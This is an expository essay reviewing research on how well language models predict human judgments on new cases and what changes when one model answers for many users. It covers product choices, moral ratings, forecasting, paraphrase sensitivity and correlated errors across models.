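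Underspecification can also affect how models choose products. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. Some prompts suggested pleasure, for example by calling the purchase a small treat, and others suggested practicality. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested pleasure, as people do.

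According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers varied prices and qualities to test whether ten of the models showed the same two shifts. Both shifts appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. In 62%, only one appeared, and in 12%, both went in the opposite direction.

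An invented example shows why this matters for a new case. A premium jar of jam has 10 more points of quality than a standard one and costs $2 more. On an ordinary day, a shopper weights each point of quality at 1 and each dollar at 6, so the extra quality is worth 10, the extra cost counts for 12, and the shopper buys the standard jar. When the shopper is buying a treat, the weights become 2 and 4, and the shopper buys the premium jar (20 against 8). A model might keep the weights at 1 and 6 but add a flat bonus of 4 to the premium jar whenever the prompt mentions a treat. It would then also choose the premium jar as a treat (14 against 12), and so match the shopper in both situations. But if the price difference rises to $3, the shopper still buys the premium jar as a treat (20 against 12), while the model switches to the standard one (14 against 18).

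Sun and colleagues collected no human data of their own, so their results show how models differ from a theory of human choice rather than from people. If the theory is wrong about people, the 26% figure may understate how closely the models match them.

Choosing the model or prompt that best fits the available answers doesn't ensure accurate predictions about new cases and can make them worse. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) concerns experiments in which some people receive a *treatment*, such as a persuasive message, and others don't. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the two groups' average answers. When the researchers chose prompts that brought simulated answers closer to those of untreated people, the predicted treatment effects became less accurate. Untreated people's answers contained no information about how people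 respond to the treatment, so prompts that fitted those answers equally well could predict very different effects.

A defender of the fourth premise could reply that people also face underspecification but usually agree, as the householder and the cleaner did about the cat, because they share an inductive bias. A model might share that bias too, but most of the evidence that it does is its match on tested items. Systems with different biases can produce the same match, so we can distinguish them only by their results on new items.

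### Forecasts of unpublished experiments

The best evidence for the premise comes from forecasting. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and more than 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as its prediction. The predictions correlated at .85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. For studies still unpublished, and so absent from the training text, the correlation was .90.

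The result held up in the later version of the study, published in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, and open-weight models also did well. The researchers added 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once and together covered 606 effects. Correlations were lower for these, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

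In a commentary on the *Nature* study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This is another error of scale, which the correlation doesn't measure. A campaign manager who relied on the raw forecast would pick a good message but expect it to change about twice as many minds as it does. Combined forecasts from the model and humans were more accurate than either alone, so the two must make partly different errors.

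Other tests had similar results but also showed limits. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was .89 for GPT-4, .87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and .07 for GPT-3.5. Yet GPT-3.5 had matched moral ratings with a correlation of .95, so a close match in one area doesn't guarantee even a weak one in another.

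*The AI interviewer* cites a study in which another team repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects, which are the average effects of changing one factor, but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions matter for new cases. For example, people think setting a deadly trap is worse than setting none when the victim is a cat, but they see nothing wrong with it when the victim is a rat. Someone who knew only how people feel on average about traps and about animals couldn't predict that difference.

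Researchers can also create items that are certain to be new. In a study from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires. It predicted the answers before anyone had given any, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*. According to 蕃新聞's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GPT-4 based one questionnaire on a psychiatric manual's descriptions of personality disorders and the other on astrology books. It predicted the average answer to each item and which answers would go together, and the predictions were close to the real data. The astrological groupings did not hold up, since people who had one "fire sign" trait often lacked the others.

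Together, these studies make it very unlikely that models match people only by remembering published results. The models that Kolluri and colleagues trained on past experiments also came closer to human answers in studies they had not seen. But an unpublished experiment is usually still a pool item. The 70 experiments had the same kinds of researchers, surveys and topics as thousands of published ones, and drew on the same population. Questionnaire items written by GPT-4 are even more likely to be pool items, because the model writes the kind of text it has learned to predict.

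Forecasting an effect is also in one respect easier than predicting an answer. If a model rates everything half a point too high in both conditions, the error cancels out of the difference between them but remains in the rating of the robot dog.

### Small changes in wording

To test reworded items, Schröder and colleagues wrote a second version of each of the 30 moral sentences, changing the meaning but keeping nearly all the words, sometimes altering a single letter. Each participant rated either the original or the reworded set. Both people and models received instructions stating that some sentences might contain surprising words and that these were not errors.

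| Change | People: original | People: reworded | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner → key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
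| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Drove an hour → a second out of their way to pick up a friend | 3.14 | 3.01 | 3.78 | 3.76 |

On average, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from .99 to .53. For the other three models, it fell from .97–.99 to .46–.64.

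The formula for pool items fails badly here. It gave an expected miss of 0.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, but with the same correction, the model's typical miss on the reworded items is 2.3 points. Someone who answered 0 to everything would typically miss by 1.3, so for these items a person would be better off without a model than with one that had passed a test at .99. In eight of the 30 cases, the model and the average person are on opposite sides of zero, which never happens with the original sentences.

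The four models also differed from one another, although they had all seemed practically identical to people on the original sentences. GPT-3.5's ratings changed by 0.75 points on average, mostly on different items from GPT-4o-mini's, and Llama 3.1 70B's changed by 1.18. This is another example of underspecification, in the same task that the argument about the robot dog started from.

Schröder and colleagues explain the results by how models learn. Training on text gives good reason to expect similar output for similar strings of words, but it doesn't guarantee human-like output for similar meanings. They cite another study in which models passed a test about what someone knows to be inside a container, then gave absurd answers when a small change made the container transparent. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone,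 a model that responds as people do to all possible inputs. If the proof is right, every such model fails on some inputs, but the proof doesn't establish how often. A company could accept a model that failed only on sentences nobody would write.

The researchers wrote the reworded sentences expecting models to fail on them, so the results don't measure how often models go wrong in ordinary use. Some of the sentences are also very strange, including one about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Llama's ratings moved almost three times as much as GPT-4o-mini's, so the weakness varies between models, and newer ones may largely have overcome it.

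Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios suggest what might replace it. Studdiford and Lupyan also changed single words, and found that the same changes often led both people and models to wrong answers. Nearly everyone knows that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but if the soup is on the table, both people and models often get the question wrong. When a second group of 70 people were given another look at questions they had answered wrongly, they tended to repeat their mistakes and some even defended them, so the human errors weren't just carelessness.

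The larger models GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer of these errors, answering correctly 87% and 90% of the time, compared with 71% for people. But both matched the pattern of human answers less well than the smaller Gemma did. A model that notices every word will agree with people about the mosquito but not about the soup. Making a model more able can therefore make its answers more or less like people's, depending on whether people notice the change in wording.

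To find out why models resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan identified artificial neurons that responded to a scenario's specific content and others that responded to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content neurons disproportionately reduced the match with people. On this evidence, the match depends heavily on familiar associations, such as the one between stoves and warm soup. People and models share many of these associations but have few about robot dogs.

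### Centaur and its critics

If ordinary models don't generalize as people do, researchers may be able to train one that does. Binz and colleagues tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments and called the resulting model Centaur.

Centaur predicted the behaviour of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted human behaviour well on tasks with a new cover story for a familiar problem, tasks with a changed structure, such as an extra option to choose from, and tasks from a new domain. The new cover stories change many of the words but keep the underlying problem, which is nearly the reverse of the moral rewordings. Good results on them don't show that a model will respond correctly when the meaning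 changes but nearly all the words stay the same.

Binz and colleagues described Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Schröder and colleagues tested this claim on the moral sentences. Centaur's correlation with people fell from .99 on the original sentences to .61 on the reworded ones, where plain Llama's correlation was .64. Training on ten million human responses had made no visible difference to how the model handled a change of meaning.

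The statistics are less clear-cut for these two models than for GPT-4o-mini. People's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at .54, compared with .83 for Centaur's, but with only 30 items this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In a second test, separate lines for people and Centaur fitted the relationship between original and reworded ratings significantly better than a single line did, so the evidence still favours a real difference.

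Bowers and colleagues raised three broader objections to Centaur, which Schröder and colleagues summarize. They argued that Binz and colleagues had not given the model difficult tests, that nothing limits its memory or speed as human biology limits ours, and that it is unclear how to extract a psychological theory from it. The third objection matters to psychologists but not to a company that only wants to predict answers, while the second matters to both. A model without human limits can match people on tasks where those limits make no difference, then do something no person could do on a task where the limits matter. Its results on the earlier tasks would not show that this could happen.

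### Whether new cases are the disputed ones

A model's match to people also depends on how much people agree with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They took 50 requests with 15 responses each and had 25 people rate the quality of every response from 1 to 5. They then compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six *reward models* and four models instructed to act as judges. Developers use reward models in preference training to stand in for human raters.

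For all three kinds of scorer, the correlation with the average human rating dropped substantially on the responses that people disagreed about most. It also dropped among responses of similar average quality. The results were the same when people instead compared two responses to the same request.

Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the average of 25 ratings varies by chance, and varies more when raters disagree more. Suppose individual ratings of the disputed responses have a standard deviation of 1.4. Their averages then have a chance error of 1.4 ÷ √25, or 0.28. If the true averages of these responses have a standard deviation of only 0.3, a scorer that gave every true average exactly would still correlate only .73 with the measured averages. For typical responses, where these two standard deviations might be 0.8 and 0.5, the same scorer would reach .95.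 Jiang and colleagues suggest that the drop also occurs because developers mostly train models on examples that people agree about.

The moral sentences provide some evidence that new cases are more often disputed. The standard deviation of people's ratings averaged 1.6 for the original sentences and 2.2 for the reworded ones, and it rose for 28 of the 30 items. The average ratings also moved closer to zero, the middle of the scale, from a typical distance of 2.9 points to 1.1.

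There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary, so some of the extra disagreement comes from ratings moving towards the middle. Second, psychologists had chosen the original sentences as examples of clearly good or clearly bad behaviour, so almost any change would have made them less clear. Many new cases are easy to judge. For example, few people would object to returning a neighbour's lost robot dog, even though nobody has surveyed people about it.

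The same selection affects real use, however. Researchers tend to build tests from clear cases because they need items everyone understands, while people tend to ask for advice about unclear ones. For example, someone may ask about switching off the barking robot dog because their friends disagree about whether it was wrong. A model's score on clear cases will then overstate how closely it matches people on the questions it receives.

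The company could avoid much of this problem by drawing its test items at random from those questions and asking a few hundred people to answer them. The robot dog question would then belong to the pool the test items came from, and the formula would give an accurate expected miss. That would work until the questions changed, for instance because many more households had bought robot dogs.

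## What changes when one system answers for everyone

The argument's fifth premise is that a regularity found across many people, items or runs carries over to the single answer one system gives to one user. Suppose the company surveys people about the robot dog, and 70% say switching it off is wrong while 30% say it is acceptable. Anyone who asks a randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of hearing "wrong". We can't infer from the survey what users will get from the company's model, because very different systems could fit the same percentages.

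### Three kinds of single system

- An *average answerer* gives the average human answer to every question, or the most common answer if the options are yes and no.
- A *fresh draw* picks an answer at random from the human distribution every time someone asks.
- A *stand-in* gives one particular person's answers to every question, whoever asks.

The average answerer always calls switching off the dog wrong, and 70% of users agree with it. The fresh draw calls it wrong 70% of the time, so it has a 58% chance of agreeing with a random user (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The stand-in always gives the same answer, but we can't predict which one without knowing the person it stands in for. If that person was chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that the stand-in will tell every user the act was acceptable.

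The three also differ in whether their answers to related questions fit together. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a court that must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. Three judges could vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
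| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority is not. An average answerer that matched the majority on each question would repeat the contradiction. A fresh draw would contradict itself 48% of the time, because its three answers could come from different judges. A stand-in for any one judge never would. (Averages of numbers are safer when the questions are linked by a sum. If three friends each estimate the cost of the food, the drinks and the whole dinner, their average estimates still add up.)

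A chatbot might also be consistent within a conversation but not between conversations. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. Similarly, a model might defend one view of the robot dog throughout a conversation and the opposite view in the next.

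Each design needs different evidence. An average answerer should match the mean human judgment on new items and vary little between runs. A fresh draw should match the distribution of human answers over repeated runs of one prompt, a property that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls distributional pluralism. A stand-in should match the same person over many questions, including questions not used to choose that person. Without those questions, the match could be luck. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, at least one of them would probably agree with the model on all ten.

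*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 physicians in the United States on 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The physicians' median level of disagreement corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. Each model answered every case ten times at temperature 1, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. A model's answers were no more varied on cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was −.005), so repeated answers from one model clearly do not vary the way answers from different physicians do.

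Chandak and colleagues then used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician and model gave to four values, including the patient's autonomy. 95% of individual physicians fell within a certain distance of the physicians' pooled profile, and so did eight of the models. The other four gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% in the pooled profile. Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the models resemble an opinionated physician, which would make them more like stand-ins.

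The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against fresh draws. Each physician answered each case only once, so the individual profiles are noisy, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the data couldn't rule out equal weights on all four values. This noise widens the range of physician profiles, so a model can fall inside it more easily. A model with a profile similar to a physician's might also choose differently from that physician on new cases.

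### A thousand decisions

Suppose 1,000 people face the same choice independently, and each has a 70% chance of choosing A and a 30% chance of choosing B. On average 300 choose B, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5. The number will nearly always be between 270 and 330. If all 1,000 consult one system and follow its advice, the result depends on the design:

| Who decides | Average number of B answers | Standard deviation |
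|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent people | 300 | 14.5 |
| A fresh draw at each consultation | 300 | 14.5 |
| A stand-in for one randomly chosen person | 300 | 458 |
| An average answerer | 0 | 0 |

The stand-in gives either no B answers or 1,000, so the count is always at least 300 away from its average. A researcher who tested many stand-ins and pooled their answers would find the human percentages, but users of any one stand-in would all get the same answer.

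This matters even when the deciders aren't identical. If every pair of *n* decisions has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total is 1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ* times what it would be if the decisions were independent. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 14.5 to 146. Relative to the number of people, the total then varies about as much as it would for ten independent people.

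If B is a mistake, independent people make about 300 mistakes, while the stand-in has a 30% chance of making 1,000. The expected number is the same, but the stand-in is more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, as it would for a hospital that can absorb 300 unnecessary admissions but not 1,000. On the other hand, a developer can correct one system for everyone at once if somebody notices the mistake.

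Problems with an answer may be harder to notice when everyone relies on one system, because asking it again will usually produce the same answer. Two independent people disagree 42% of the time in this example, so someone who doubts the first person's answer has a fair chance of getting a different one from the second. Chandak and colleagues make this point about medicine, where patients can seek a second opinion from another doctor but have no similar safeguard when one model gives all the advice.

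Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared system can do worse overall even when it is more accurate than each person it replaces. For example, suppose two firms each hire one person from a large pool with one outstanding applicant. An algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time and second 10% of the time. If both firms use it, they hire its top two choices, so one of them hires her 70% of the time. If the firms instead use two recruiters who work independently and each rank her first 50% of the time, one of them hires her at least 75% of the time.

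### The argument from averaging

A defender of the average answerer can reply that averages are often more accurate than individuals. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls the underlying identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Here the crowd error is the squared distance between the average answer and the truth. The average individual error is the average squared distance between each person's answer and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each person's answer and the average answer.

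Suppose five people guess that 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80 guests will come to a party, and 60 come. The average guess is 50, so the crowd error is 100. The individual squared errors are 1,600, 900, 100, 100 and 400, which average 620. The guesses are the same five numbers as in the camping example, so the diversity is again 520, and 620 − 520 gives the crowd error of 100.

A model that always answers 50 has the same error as the crowd, even though its answers never vary. Low spread therefore doesn't make a system inaccurate. A system that reliably gave the average of what people would have guessed would have a much smaller squared error than a typical person making a guest list.

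The identity doesn't show that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) notes that the identity's three terms can't vary independently. If the guesses had been 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, diversity would have risen to 1,360, but the average individual error would have risen to 1,460, leaving the crowd error at 100. The identity also requires a true value. The party example has one, but people who disagree about the robot dog may not agree that there is a correct rating.

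The more serious problem for the defender is that a model may not accurately predict the crowd's average on a new case. Errors in a crowd cancel because different people notice different things about the question. A model that has learned the averages from past questions has the results of that process, but no crowd has considered the new question. A clerk at Galton's livestock show who had memorized the height, girth and average guess for 100 oxen could come close to the crowd's average for another ordinary ox. If the next animal were a heavily pregnant cow, some visitors would allow for the calf, but the clerk's records would not show by how much.

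The clerk may still do better than most visitors. Suppose a model typically misses the crowd's average by 9.5 points, as the corrected twins did in the earlier example, and its misses are unrelated to the crowd's own error. Its expected squared error in the party example is then 100 + 9.5², or about 190, which is worse than the crowd's 100 but far better than the average guest's 620. The model does worse than a typical individual only when its typical miss exceeds 23 points. That is unlikely for a pool item, but for an outside case nobody knows the size of the miss in advance.

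Asking one model many times doesn't replace asking many people. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million answers from 15 models that anyone can download. The questions called for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the model's errors on each question had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

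The reason is that about 91% of the variance in the errors came from mistakes that a model repeated every time it answered a question. By the same formula as for the 1,000 decisions, 30 answers with a correlation of .906 are worth

30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent answers. When copies of a model discussed their estimates over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the repeated mistakes hardly changed. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 had the opposite effect on disagreement and changed the error of the average by about 1% at most. The models were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so larger ones might gain more from averaging.

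### Predictability across wordings

A uniform system is predictable when the prompt stays the same, even if it isn't especially accurate. But users describe their problems in their own words, so two people asking about the same robot dog will rarely send the same prompt.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided who was at fault. The researchers then changed irrelevant details, retold the story from a different point of view, or changed how they asked for the verdict. The table shows how often the verdict changed:

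| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three identical runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Small edits to the story | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Different point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

(The first row counts any dilemma on which the three runs weren't unanimous. The system message is a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions.)

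GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the same prompt was repeated, yet moving the instructions to another part of the prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. Run-to-run consistency is therefore a poor guide to which model will be stable when the format changes. It is a better guide to which of a given model's verdicts are likely to change, since dilemmas on which a model's repeated answers varied were also more likely to get a different verdict after a change to the story (correlations from .23 to .49).

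The results for point of view may overstate the effect of narration alone, because the retellings also removed the forum's jargon and the researchers adapted the question to fit. The last two rows cover only 100 dilemmas. But a company that adds a chatbot to its website also chooses where to put instructions, so a score measured with one layout may not apply to its product.

Wording also affects answers to factual questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked four models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five runs of each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, correctness varied more between wordings than between runs. On one test, Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time between two runs with the same wording and 17.2% of the time between two different wordings.

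Other studies found more stable moral judgments. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five recent model families ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and each gave the same verdict on at least nine pairs. In the medical study, rewording the sentences that carried the ethical conflict changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when Chandak and colleagues repeated the case unchanged. Reversing the values at stake changed 23% of decisions. So the models responded to the content of a case, and paraphrasing alone seldom changed their judgments.

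*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found no reliable shift in four models' behaviour across 262 paraphrased prompts. This is weaker evidence of stability because it concerns the overall rate of a behaviour. If 20 answers changed from yes to no and 20 others from no to yes, the rate would stay the same, but 40 users would get a different answer.

Researchers disagree about what such changes mean. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models' advice depended on whether a question was framed for a yes or a no, which wasn't true of people. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the models' moral judgments don't shift. This disagreement matters for deciding whether a model has a stable moral view, but on either interpretation, a user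 can receive the wrong advice because of how they phrased the question.

Because of these differences, 1,000 users who describe one case in their own words may get different answers. But this variety isn't a substitute for human disagreement. Two people with the same opinion of the robot dog could get opposite verdicts because one wrote "I switched it off" and the other wrote about "a neighbour". To estimate how often this happens, the company would have to test the descriptions users write, in its product's layout.

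### Whether other models restore the variety

Users could get a second opinion by asking a different company's model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would be drawn to them too. The figures therefore show that the models' errors aren't independent, but they don't show that models' errors are more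 alike than people's.

Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

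Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Google model and a large Alibaba model made more similar errors than two Alibaba models of different sizes. Fortuna and Bertalanič did find that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging repeated answers from each one separately. But none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

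*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of .77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. Some of that correlation is unavoidable. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors will be in the same direction even if they worked independently.

Weighting the models' forecasts might extract more from the differences that remain between them. Douven combined 15 models' forecasts using weights learned from 160 earlier questions. On 94 new questions, the combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. The weights depended more on how unusual a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. However, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from making overconfident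 forecasts less extreme. The method also needs past questions with known outcomes, which moral disputes don't provide.

When judgments are correlated, the same people can lose out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. That figure was about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, and it would be 75% if all the firms used the same model. Random ranking is again a low baseline, because human recruiters also tend to agree about who is qualified. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm throughout a field raises the risk of such exclusion, and argue that it can increase or reduce people's control over their prospects.

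Models differ more on questions of value than their shared factual errors might suggest. The four models that judged the Reddit dilemmas agreed with one another on only 71% of them on average. In the medical study, the 12 models' value profiles were on average nearly as far apart as the physicians', and the difference in spread wasn't statistically significant. Someone facing a hard medical choice could therefore hear a range of views by asking several of these models, but would mostly hear the same view by asking one of them repeatedly.
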